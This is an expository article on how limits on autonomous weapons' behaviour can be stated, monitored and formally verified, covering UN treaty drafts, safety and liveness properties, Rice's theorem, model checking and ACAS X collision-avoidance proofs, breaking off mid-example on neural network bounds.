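# Verifying bounds on what an autonomous weapon will do

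## What an autonomous weapon is, and how bounding differs from predicting

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that finds and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. People decide what it should look for, sometimes years in advance, and other people launch it or switch it on. Its software then compares sensor data with a stored description and triggers an attack when the two match. Armed forces have used weapons like this for decades, mostly against missiles, aircraft and radars. Nobody can list the targets beforehand, because they depend on what the weapon encounters. A commander or a regulator may still know a good deal about what the weapon will not do, because it is possible to bound a weapon's behaviour without predicting exactly what it will do.

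Diplomats have spent years on the definition, mainly in a Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva that works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group's December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a functionally integrated set of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A sub-paragraph adds that a system still counts when an operator sets the parameters of the target. Without that clause, the definition would cover almost nothing, because all such weapons work from criteria that people wrote. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper from the British disarmament group Article 36, calls these criteria a target profile, meaning the conditions under which the system will apply force.

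The group changed the wording in the final report it adopted on 4 September 2026. The new version covers any combination of components "operating together" that "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target with loss of life. Before the adoption, the chair said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever purpose its designers had. On this reading, a system is an autonomous weapon if people give it a class of targets and it determines which objects within that class to attack, but the case is different if the people planning the attack have themselves picked out a particular enemy formation. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported from the review conference in November that the legal standing of anything that grows out of the report remains open.

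The new wording can make it unclear what a guarantee covers. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the node that spots a target and the node that fires may change from one engagement to the next, so the set of components that makes up the "weapon" may not be fixed. A guarantee is a claim about a definite system, so nobody can check it without knowing which sensors and programs belong to that system.

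### Three weapons

The oldest familiar case is the close-in defence gun on a warship. A radar searches the sky around the ship, a computer tracks whatever approaches, and in automatic mode the gun fires at any object whose speed and course fit the profile of an incoming missile. This can take a few seconds, too little time for a sailor to approve each shot, so the crew switches on automatic mode when it expects an attack and watches, ready to stop the gun. In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote that most autonomous weapons of the time likewise attacked objects, worked under live human supervision, and ran in autonomous mode for limited periods in places with few civilians. It cited a 2017 survey that found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting, 49 of which met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous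 weapon.

A loitering munition is a cross between a missile and a drone that circles over an area until a target appears. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) explains that a crew can launch the Israeli Harpy, which attacks radars, into a designated area with no information about where any radar is. The Harpy orbits, detects radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, and dives on a confirmed match. If the radar goes silent, the Harpy breaks off the attack. Humans have decided in advance that hostile radars are legitimate objectives, compiled the library and set how close a match has to be, but they have not chosen which radar to attack.

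The last case is a drone that searches twenty square kilometres of countryside for military vehicles, using a camera and image-recognition software. A vehicle seen from above is much less distinctive than a radar's signal, and the software has to use shapes, edges and heat patterns as proxies for whether the object is a rocket launcher or, in the Lieber Institute's example, an ice-cream van.

According to the ICRC, the user of any of these weapons, including the gun and the drone, does not know the specific target or exactly when and where the attack will happen. This has little to do with technical sophistication, since most of the weapons the ICRC describes ran on simple written rules and used no machine learning.

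### Predictions and bounds

Predicting what an autonomous weapon will do means specifying an outcome, such as a drone hitting the second truck in a column at about ten past four. A bound only rules out some outcomes, such as the drone firing outside a particular valley, so someone can know the bound without knowing whether the drone will hit the truck.

Let *e* stand for everything the weapon may meet during a mission (terrain, weather, vehicles, signals, the timing of each) and let *f*(*e*) be what the weapon does in response. Predicting its behaviour requires knowing *f* and enough of the actual *e*. A bound is a claim that *f*(*e*) lies in a set *S* of permitted behaviours for every *e* within a stated range *E*, the operating conditions, so it does not depend on which *e* in *E* the weapon actually meets. A weaker kind of bound tolerates exceptions at a stated rate, for instance a chance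 below one in ten thousand that *f*(*e*) falls outside *S* on any one mission. This bound includes a probability, but it does not predict which mission will go wrong.

Maximum range is the simplest example of a bound. An engineer can use the amount of propellant a missile carries to calculate a distance it cannot exceed, wherever the crew aims it, without knowing what it will encounter on the way. Suppose a loitering munition has a maximum airspeed of 180 kilometres an hour and carries fuel for at most two hours. In still air, it can get no more than 360 kilometres from its launch point under power. A tailwind of up to 50 kilometres an hour raises that limit to 460 kilometres, and the engineer should add an allowance for the glide after the engine stops.

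The same calculation shows two weaknesses in this bound. It depends on the operating conditions, so the figure of 460 kilometres is wrong in a wind of 80 kilometres an hour. It is also very loose. A circle with a radius of 460 kilometres covers about 665,000 square kilometres, more than the area of mainland France, so knowing that the weapon will stay inside it is of almost no use to a commander. Confining it to an area ten kilometres by ten would be far more useful, but limited fuel cannot guarantee that. It requires working navigation, a correct map, and a mechanism that stops the weapon at the edge, and each of these can fail. Bounds that are easy to establish tend to be loose, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from trying to tighten them.

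Much of the policy writing proposes bounds where prediction fails. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, argues that mobile weapons make it harder for an operator to foresee where and when an attack will occur, and concludes that rules should limit how long and over what area they operate. United States policy, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) summarises it, requires a system to stay within the geographic area and other constraints its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or go back to the operator. Neither approach requires anyone to predict the target. The December 2025 rolling text would prohibit the use of weapons whose effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as the law requires, and it also lists operational limits of the kind PAX wants. Anticipating effects is closer to predicting, while limiting them is closer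 to bounding, and a weapon could do well on one and badly on the other.

Bounding a weapon can still help predict what it will do. The ICRC observes that constraints on the task, environment, duration and area make the consequences of using an autonomous system more predictable. If the search area shrinks from a province to one stretch of road, and scouts have counted four vehicles there, the bound on area comes close to a forecast, though that forecast also depends on the scouts' count.

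### Verification, validation, testing and certification

Engineers use four terms to describe how people come to rely on such claims. Verification means showing that a system meets its written specification. Validation means showing that both the specification and the system suit the real use. Testing means running all or part of the system under chosen conditions and recording what it does, and the results can support verification or validation. Certification is an authority's formal decision that the evidence is good enough for a stated use.

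Suppose the specification of the vehicle-hunting drone reads: "The drone shall not release a munition while its position is outside the search area." Engineers might verify this by analysing the release software line by line and by flying the drone across the boundary two hundred times with a dummy load. Even if the drone passed both checks, a munition released just inside the boundary could land three hundred metres beyond it. The specification restricts where the drone releases a munition, but the people across the boundary care where the munition lands. This is a failure of validation, and further checking of the software against the same specification would not reveal it. An authority that certified the drone on this evidence would be making a bad decision even though the verification was sound.

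Lawyers use "verification" differently from engineers. Under the laws of war, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. The Lieber Institute stresses that this duty applies to the specific object under attack, so nobody can complete it at launch if the weapon selects its own targets. Engineers verify a type of system, and mostly finish before the mission begins. A weapon could pass their verification and still attack an object that nobody had verified as a military objective.

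### Reliability, explainability and human control

Debates about these weapons often conflate several desirable qualities. According to the Lieber Institute, the June 2026 draft from Geneva called for the critical functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) notes that the final report omitted all four words. A bound differs from each of these qualities, and omitting the words does not make bounds easier or harder to establish.

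Reliability, in the ICRC's usage, measures how often a system fails. For safety, how it fails can matter more. A munition that fails to start half the time is unreliable, but it still cannot fly further than its fuel allows. A drone that works correctly on 999 missions in a thousand is reliable by most standards, but that figure doesn't show what happens on the remaining mission, when the drone might do nothing or might fly past the boundary and attack a town.

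Explainability is the ability to give an understandable reason why a system produced a given output. Image-recognition networks are notoriously poor at this. But if a simple, separate switch cuts power to the release mechanism outside the permitted area, engineers can establish the area limit by studying the switch, without understanding the network. Studying the switch cannot establish a limit on which objects the drone attacks inside the area, because that depends entirely on the network's classification.

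Human control is the hardest idea to separate from bounding, because setting limits is one way people exercise control. But a weapon can be tightly bounded without being under human control. An anti-vehicle mine stays where it was buried and explodes at most once, yet nobody controls it after the soldiers leave. Supervision does not by itself bound a weapon either. A supervisor needs an accurate picture of the situation, enough time, and a working means of intervening, and the ICRC warns that people who have all three may still trust the machine too much.

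### Predictability as a test of acceptability

About a decade ago, discussions in Geneva took up the question of whether a weapon is predictable enough to use. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a talk to the states meeting there, Wendell Wallach (2016) argued that the older engineering standard of reliability was no longer enough for machines with growing autonomy. He considers a weapon predictable if, within the task limits of its design, it behaves as people anticipated and produces the result they intended. Nothing short of a law of physics is perfectly predictable, so predictability is a matter of degree and could in theory be expressed as a probability.

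Wallach's case against autonomous weapons starts from the idea that they are complex adaptive systems, which occasionally act in unforeseen ways and can reorganise abruptly. Such systems fail through human error and design flaws, but also through what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents, disasters in which no one does anything wrong. People also misjudge the odds of rare events and fail to think of some of them at all. Wallach argued that only exhaustive testing could reveal whether such a system will misbehave, and that no military can afford it, especially when each software fix requires another round. Risk is the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences, so it rises with the power of the munition. Wallach wanted a broad prohibition and saw autonomous nuclear weapons as the clearest case for it, but conceded that states might differ over how much unpredictability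 they would accept.

That concession leaves the test without a threshold. The argument about testing is persuasive for a weapon's whole behaviour, but the range calculation above needed no exhaustive testing because it made a much narrower claim. Bounds also matter for Wallach's formula. If a weapon carries four munitions and none can harm anyone more than fifty metres from where it lands, those two facts cap the consequences even when the probability of error is unknown. For a nuclear warhead, the cap is too high to reassure anyone, which is a good reason to treat that case separately. The formula therefore supports the severity of the nuclear prohibition better than it supports a ban on everything else.

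*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Arthur Holland Michel, 2020), a later report for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, separates two kinds of predictability that Wallach's definition had covered together. Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs a task as it did in testing or earlier use. Operational predictability is how far people can anticipate its individual actions once it is in the field.

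Technical predictability falls when conditions in the field differ from those in testing. Matt Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, imagines a weapon with a clean record in several wars that is sent into street fighting in Sana'a with orders to strike sniper nests. It fires on a house with ten civilians inside because houses with similar features had often hidden snipers in an earlier conflict. Soldiers who knew the street would have realised that glare from a nearby glass building made the house a poor position for a sniper. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, argues that some failures of real systems in the field are inevitable, even though they can't be anticipated individually.

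Operational predictability can be low even when the weapon works as designed. Suppose a radar-seeking munition runs fully deterministic software, so the same inputs always produce the same output. It dives on the first signal that matches its library. Two hostile radars stand forty kilometres apart in the search area, one in open desert and one beside a village. The desert crew plans to switch on at 10:04 and the village crew at 10:05. If both keep to time, the munition hits the radar in the desert. If a faulty generator delays the desert crew by two minutes, it hits the one beside the village. Replaying the recorded signals would produce the same dive every time, but the officer who launched the weapon could have read every line of its code and still not known which radar it would hit. In the notation used earlier, the officer knew *f* but not *e*. Given a sound mechanism for keeping the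 munition inside the search area, the officer could have known at launch that there would be at most one strike and that it would fall within that area. Both bounds hold in either case, but they do not rule out a strike beside the village.

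## Which limits can be stated and checked

Both of the bounds that held for that officer are containment bounds, which limit where a weapon operates, for how long, and how many times it attacks. A target bound limits what kinds of object it may attack, such as radars or armoured vehicles. An effect bound limits the harm an attack causes, such as injuries to civilians. The law mostly deals with effects. At the Geneva group's last session, the ICRC's delegate said that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon (automatic transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

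Diplomats have mostly drafted limits of the other two kinds. Section III, paragraph 7 of the December 2025 rolling text from the GGE on LAWS lists measures by which states should keep these weapons under human judgement and control. Each measure leaves out a detail that someone must supply before the measure can be checked.

| Limit in paragraph 7 | Kind of bound | Missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Containment | A number of minutes or hours |
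| Geographical scope; defined perimeter | Containment | Coordinates, and whether they apply to the weapon or to the point of impact |
| Number of engagements | Containment | A number, and a definition of one engagement |
| Types of targets; military objects only | Target | A list of object types |
| Timely deactivation, or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Helps to enforce containment | The longest acceptable delay |
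| No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | Protects the other limits from the weapon's own software | A list of the parameters, and a meaning for "significant" |

The paragraph treats limits on scale as a way to make effects easier to anticipate and control, but it sets no ceiling on harm, so none of its limits is an effect bound. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, proposes a similar list but adds controls on the environment, such as using the weapon only where there are no civilians.

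The ICRC's delegate acknowledged that the draft measures set no thresholds for area or time. That is reasonable in an international text, since half an hour may be too long over a city and eight hours harmless over open sea. Even without a set threshold, engineers can try to verify that the weapon makes no attack later than *T* after launch, for any duration *T* the crew enters. Whether *T* is short enough for the place is a question of validation, which comes up again on every mission. By then the draft no longer included the number of engagements, and the ICRC joined Portugal, Ireland and Egypt in asking for it to be restored. That limit is among the easiest in the table to check, because it needs only a counter.

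### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists had a way of classifying such limits long before anyone applied it to weapons, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave the standard definitions in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They describe an execution as the infinite sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, … that a system passes through, where a system that stops repeats its last state forever. A property is the set of all executions that satisfy some requirement.

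A safety property has the form "this never happens". Formally, *P* is a safety property if every execution that violates *P* has a finite beginning from which no continuation satisfies *P*. "The drone never fires outside the valley" is a safety property, because once the drone has fired outside the valley, nothing it does afterwards can undo the violation. A safety property in this technical sense may have nothing to do with anyone's safety. A liveness property has the form "this eventually happens". Formally, *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies *P*. "The drone eventually returns to base" is a liveness property, because however long the drone has been away, it might still come back.

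Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the requirement that a drone stay inside its area until it lands at its base combines the safety property "the drone never leaves the area before landing" with the liveness property "the drone eventually lands at its base".

Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. Nobody can show that a weapon has violated a requirement to deactivate eventually, but a requirement to deactivate within ten seconds of an order can be checked once the ten seconds have passed. The rolling text's word "timely" therefore needs a number. Its phrase "can be deactivated" means that the weapon would shut down if somebody gave the order, so a flight on which nobody gave it provides no evidence either way. Engineers have to restate the requirement as "whenever the order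 arrives, the weapon makes no attack more than ten seconds later", and then examine the mechanism or test it by giving the order.

Every limit in the table becomes a safety property once its details are filled in. A weapon that is never used would satisfy all of them, so an army also needs evidence that the weapon works.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider returned to the subject in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which considers mechanisms that watch a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has information about what the program has done so far, but not about what it would do later or on another run. It therefore has to judge each execution by itself, and it cannot allow a forbidden beginning on the chance that a later step will correct it. It can enforce a rule only if every violation is detectable after finitely many steps.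 Together these conditions define a safety property, so no monitor of this kind can enforce a limit that is not one. For example, it cannot enforce a requirement that a drone eventually return to base, because a drone that has not yet returned has broken no rule, and halting it would prevent it from returning. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later showed that monitors able to insert or suppress actions can enforce somewhat more.

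A limit can be a safety property and still be impossible for a monitor to enforce. For weapons, the most important condition is that the monitor can measure what is being limited. Suppose that two flights produce identical sensor readings up to the moment before a shot, and that the shot would break the limit on one flight but not on the other. The monitor has to treat both flights the same way. It can allow both shots and fail to enforce the limit, or block both and enforce a stricter limit than the one specified.

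Blocking every release near the boundary, including some that would have been safe, often leaves most of the area usable. For example, suppose a search area is ten kilometres by ten, the navigation error never exceeds 50 metres, and munitions land at most 300 metres from the point below their release. A monitor that blocks every release within 350 metres of the measured boundary then keeps all the munitions inside the true boundary. The drone can still release over a square 9.3 kilometres on a side, about 86 per cent of the original area. This margin also fixes the earlier specification, which limited only the point of release, because it accounts for where the munitions land. The calculation depends on knowing the largest possible measurement error.

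### Four limits compared

The limit "never fire outside this area" can be stated and checked because it is a safety property and depends on position, a physical quantity that instruments measure with an error engineers can often bound. The discussion of enforcement covers how engineers build monitors for such limits and what happens when navigation fails.

"Never attack anything but a tank" is also a safety property, since one attack on a bus violates it permanently. But the monitor can identify a tank only from an image and a score from recognition software, so the limit it can enforce is "never attack an object that scores below 0.95". Raising the threshold to 0.99 will block some mistakes, but no known margin in the score, comparable to the 50 metres for position, guarantees that the software will not mistake a bus for a tank. How often such mistakes happen is a statistical question that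 belongs with targets not fixed in advance.

The choice of target class can narrow this gap. Lawyers distinguish objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, from those that become military objectives through their use, location or purpose. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to carrying civilians before the strike. The bus looks the same throughout, so even perfect recognition of buses would not reveal its status. A tank's status is much more closely tied to its shape. To reduce the risk to civilians, the ICRC wanted the group to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature, and it objected when a later draft dropped the restriction. The restriction would also bring the legal category closer to something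 a sensor can detect.

"Never attack a person who is surrendering" also has the form of a safety property. But surrender is an intention, which people communicate by raising their hands, dropping a rifle or waving a shirt, and which soldiers recognise from context. No finite list of postures covers every case. A wounded soldier may be unable to raise an arm, and somebody may surrender after the munition has left the drone. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on people who are wounded or surrendering.

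It proposes prohibiting weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. "Never target a person" is stricter than "never attack a person who is surrendering", and it is easier to check because nobody has to recognise surrender. An inspector could read the signal library of a radar-seeking munition and confirm that every entry describes a radar. For a camera-guided drone, the inspector would still have to check whether it can recognise people, although telling people from vehicles is easier than telling who is surrendering. Even this limit does not protect the crew of a tank, who may also want to surrender.

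"Never cause disproportionate harm" fails in a different way. The law of armed conflict prohibits an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. As Singapore's delegate pointed out in the United Nations transcript, this standard is prospective and does not demand perfect prediction. Whether an attack was lawful therefore depends on the harm and the advantage that people could expect beforehand. Suppose two strikes are physically identical, with the same munition, the same kind of truck and the same injuries to two bystanders, but one truck carried the only spare parts for an air-defence battery and the other carried blankets. The first strike might be proportionate and the second not, but the drone's sensor record could not be used to distinguish them.

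A monitor could enforce a substitute, such as "never release a munition when the camera detects more than two people within fifty metres". This might prevent a great deal of harm, but the rule still depends on what the camera detects, and a person must decide beforehand that two is the right number for this target. The United Kingdom's delegate described the law in roughly this way, saying that people judge the expected effects and advantage, and control measures then implement that judgement.

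### The argument from Rice's theorem

Some writers deny that anyone could verify limits like these in general, even the limit on area. The argument rests on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, applied it to artificial agents. Jilk's subject was general artificial intelligence, but the formalism covers any program that senses and acts, so his premises carry over to a weapon:

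1. The weapon's software is a program that takes the history of past actions and sensor readings and computes the next action.
2. A standard of behaviour divides all possible histories into good and bad ones.
3. The standard is not trivial (some histories are good and some are bad), and it is viable, meaning that a weapon with a good history always has a good next action available.
4. Some programs therefore always meet the standard, and others do not.
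5. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property that some programs have and others lack.
6. So no general automated procedure can verify that a weapon meets the standard.

Step 5 follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any weapon software will never fire outside the area. Take any program *M*, and write weapon software that first runs *M* and fires outside the area if *M* stops. This software never fires outside the area exactly when *M* never stops. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether any *M* stops, which Turing proved impossible.

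Step 3 contains a slip. In Jilk's model, the weapon acts before it receives the next sensor reading, yet his definition of viability lets the good action depend on that reading. Under a standard such as "the action must match whatever the sensor shows next", a good action always exists in his sense, but no program could reliably choose it. Every program then fails, so a checker that always outputs "no" is correct. Elsewhere in the paper, Jilk defines a condition that fixes this by requiring that the final reading not affect whether a history is good. The repaired argument works for rules about what a weapon does, but many rules about what happens as a result break that condition.

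Even with the repair, the conclusion rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs. As Jilk says, it leaves open a proof about any particular program. For example, a drone might carry a large stock of munitions, with a small routine controlling their release. The routine keeps a count that starts at zero. When the recognition software requests a release, the routine checks whether the count is below four. If so, it adds one to the count and releases one munition. Otherwise it does nothing. The count rises by one with each release and cannot go above four, so the drone releases at most four munitions. The proof assumes nothing about the recognition software except that it can neither alter the count nor reach the release mechanism by another route.

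Rice's theorem applies to checkers that must return a correct "yes" or "no" for every program. It does not rule out a checker that may return "unknown", and such tools exist. An authority can refuse any weapon for which the checker returns "unknown", so the manufacturer has to write software simple enough to pass. Some safe designs will fail under this rule. Real computers also fall outside the theorem because their memory is finite, but this is of little practical use, since a single kilobyte of memory already has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.

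Jilk's more practical objection is that proofs take a lot of work. Somebody has to redo a proof whenever the code changes, and a proof about a system that learns has to cover everything it might ever perceive. He proposes a filter that passes on an action only if the action meets the standard. Developers can prove the filter correct once, even if the software behind it later changes, although new sensors or actuators would require a new standard. The release routine is a very small filter of this kind. It works because its rule depends only on a count, whereas a filter for "never attack anything but a tank" would raise the measurement problem again.

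### Decisions and outcomes

Jilk also argues that limits on an agent's decisions are not limits on outcomes. He imagines an agent with an inner component that can output only "good" or "bad", and a developer who builds the component so that it always outputs "good". The developer can easily prove that the component meets its standard, but the proof is worthless because the rest of the agent determines what happens in the world.

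This example is aimed at a 2013 proposal by Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster, who suggested that engineers separate an autonomous system's high-level decisions from its perception and movement, and verify the decisions by logic. Jilk replies that this verifies intentions. For a weapon, the proof might show that the drone attacks only objects it has classified as tanks. That would rule out some real faults, such as a software error that releases a munition with no classification at all, but it would not rule out an attack on a bus that the drone has classified as a tank. The meaning of a claim that a weapon has been "formally verified" therefore depends on whether the proved statement is about tanks or about classifications.

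Jilk goes further, arguing that absolute guarantees of good outcomes are impossible because they would need a complete model of the world, including chaotic physics and human reactions that nobody can predict. This is persuasive for his open-ended aim, an agent that only ever does good, but it does not hold for every limit on outcomes. The loitering munition's maximum range, for instance, holds whatever its software decides. Engineers can also calculate a distance that no fragment of an exploding warhead will exceed, even though nobody can predict where each one will land. Jilk leaves some room for such limits. He writes that confidence about outcomes requires strong restrictions on what the agent can do and where it operates, and containment bounds are restrictions of that kind.

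They can yield an effect bound if somebody supplies a fact about the surroundings. Suppose the drone can release at most four munitions, each able to harm people no more than fifty metres from where it lands. If there are never more than fifteen civilians within fifty metres of any point where a munition can land, the drone cannot injure more than sixty civilians. The engineers can vouch for the number of munitions and their range of harm. The limit of fifteen civilians comes from scouts, maps or a curfew, the kind of control on the environment that Boulanin and colleagues describe, and it stops being true if a market opens. Even if the bound of sixty injuries holds, whether the attack is proportionate would still depend on what it was meant to achieve.

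## Proving limits from a model of the system

The argument that the drone's release routine can never drop more than four munitions was a small example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. Unlike two hundred test flights, a proof covers every possible case. But it is a proof about a model, a mathematical description of the system, so it holds for the real weapon only as far as that description is accurate. The model of the release routine needed only a counter with one rule.

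The world outside the weapon is much harder to describe. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, point out that designers cannot model features of an environment they don't know about, so they have to rely on expectations about what could happen. Anyone relying on a proof therefore needs to know what its model contains, exactly what the proof establishes, and what it assumes.

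### Model checking a decision program

A model checker is a program that tests whether a required property holds in every state another program can reach. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) applied one to the agent, the part of an autonomous system that makes high-level choices, such as where to search next. Separate control software handled steering. They wrote the agent as a set of beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry in the agent's memory, such as "there is a person in this square", and a plan is a rule for what to do when certain beliefs and goals are present. Their checker runs the agent's actual code, so the result doesn't depend on the accuracy of a simplified copy. Whenever the agent reads its sensors, the checker tries every combination of readings the agent could receive.

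For example, suppose the vehicle-hunting drone's decision program has a search mode and an attack mode. In search mode, it checks two beliefs: whether a tank is in view and whether the drone is inside its area. If both are true, it switches to attack mode, and at the next step it releases a munition and returns to search mode. The requirement is that it never releases a munition while it believes the drone is outside the area.

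With two modes and four combinations of beliefs, the checker has eight states to examine, and it finds a failure. At one step, the drone is inside the area with a tank in view, so it switches to attack mode. By the next step, the wind has carried it across the boundary and it no longer believes it is inside, but it releases the munition anyway. A person reading the code could miss this because the code does check the boundary, but one step too early. If the programmer adds a second check just before release, the checker proves that no path leads to a failure.

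Dennis and colleagues prove a property of the agent's beliefs. The usual safety requirement is □¬*bad*, where □ means "at every future moment" and ¬ means "not". They replace it with □**B**¬*bad*, which means that at every future moment the agent believes nothing bad is happening. They acknowledge that their guarantees cover the system's decisions and not its external effects. Jilk objected to this kind of verification for the same reason.

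Dennis and colleagues show how to get from a proof about a system's beliefs to a conclusion about the world. In one example, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. The checker proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot finds the person, they had to assume that the robot believes it sees a person exactly when the two are in the same square, that it believes it is in a square exactly when it is there, and that the person stays still. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the person might keep moving to squares the robot has already searched.

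A proof about the drone needs two similar assumptions. The first is that the drone is inside the area whenever its software places it there. Engineers can make this true by adding a margin for navigation error. The second is that a tank is present whenever the software identifies one. Engineers have no similar margin to add for this, and the proof therefore assumes most of what a bound on targets was supposed to establish.

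Even so, a proof about the decision program is useful to investigators after an accident. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, note that a car may break the speed limit because it has stored the wrong limit or because it has judged that speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. If investigators know that the drone's program never releases a munition at something it has not classified as a tank, they can rule out one explanation for an attack on a bus and examine the recognition software and the hardware.

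The method needs much more computation as programs grow. Twenty yes-or-no beliefs have more than a million combinations, and the checker may have to try them all at every step. Engineers therefore reduce measurements to a few categories before the agent uses them. In the satellites that Dennis and colleagues studied, a separate layer of software turns readings such as a fuel pressure of 65.3 into beliefs such as "a thruster is broken". If that layer sets the threshold wrongly, a proof about the agent alone will not reveal the error.

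### Proving where a vehicle can go

A drone that decides to turn back at a boundary keeps moving while it turns, so a proof about where it goes has to include its motion. Engineers use a hybrid model, which combines instantaneous decisions with differential equations for the movement between them. Some well-developed proofs of this kind concern ACAS X, a US Federal Aviation Administration system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is on a collision course.

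The event to rule out is a near mid-air collision, in which the intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, explain that verifying the ACAS X software directly is infeasible because it chooses its advice by interpolating in a precomputed table of scores. The table has more than 29 million regions, which give rise to at least half a trillion cases. Researchers instead worked out a safe region for a piece of advice, meaning a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice will always avoid a near mid-air collision. A safe region does not depend on how the software chose the advice.

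Suppose two aircraft fly towards each other at the same height, closing at 800 feet per second. The system tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more. The ACAS X specification allows a five-second delay and then expects an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. The climbing aircraft reaches the required rate after another 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet, and takes 2.4 seconds more to gain the remaining 61 feet of the 100 feet needed. The manoeuvre takes about 10.5 seconds, during which the aircraft close by roughly 8,400 feet. Adding 500 feet for horizontal clearance gives about 8,900 feet, so the advice is safe if the aircraft are at least 9,000 feet apart when the system gives it.

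This does not predict the flight path. The pilot may react after two seconds or climb at 3,000 feet per minute, in which case the aircraft will get clear sooner.

The published proofs use letters in place of these numbers and allow for any number of instructions. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the theorem for the simplest ACAS X model in roughly this form:

(*init* ∧ *L*) → [((*advisory*; ?*L* ∪ *skip*); *acc*; *motion*)\*] *nocol*

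Here *L* means that the current advice is safe from the current position, and *init* covers some simple starting conditions. The star means that the cycle in square brackets may repeat any number of times. In each cycle, the system either issues new advice, which must pass the test *L*, or leaves the old advice in place. Then the pilot chooses an acceleration and the aircraft move. The theorem is that if *init* and *L* hold at the start, no sequence of cycles leads to a collision. One proves this by showing that each cycle leaves *L* true, much as each pass through the release routine left the count at four or below.

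The theorem assumes that pilots follow the advice within the stated delay. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, even though the older system, TCAS, had given both crews instructions. One crew had followed a contrary order from an air traffic controller instead.

The hand calculation also assumed that the intruder flies straight and level. If its pilot starts the same climb at the same moment, the vertical gap never opens. Earlier ACAS X proofs similarly assumed that the intruder keeps a constant velocity. Cleaveland and colleagues relaxed this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two players who each control one aircraft, and proved that the first player can avoid a collision whatever the second does. They still had to limit the intruder's acceleration, because nobody can guarantee escape from an aircraft that is strictly more agile.

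Researchers also compared the proved safe regions with the real system. *Case Study*, a summary of the earlier proofs, reports that the safety theorem conflicted with some of the advice given by the then-current version of ACAS X. These conflicts gave the engineers specific cases to examine, though the advice was not necessarily dangerous, since a later instruction might still have prevented a collision.

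The same method could support a containment bound for a weapon. The fixed edge of the search area would replace the moving intruder, and the proof would assume limits on speed, turning rate, wind and navigation error. If an opponent jams the navigation signal, the error may exceed its limit, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

### Bounds on a neural network

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, led to the first well-known proofs about neural networks used for safety. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce a table of scores for turning left or right. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. It computes a score for each of five possible instructions, and the system picks the instruction with the lowest score. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies the function ReLU(*z*),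 which equals *z* when *z* is positive and zero otherwise.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a tool that could prove statements about these networks. One such statement is that when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network never selects "clear of conflict", the output that means no turn is necessary. The methods are easiest to follow on a much smaller network. Let the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and let the output be

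*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1).

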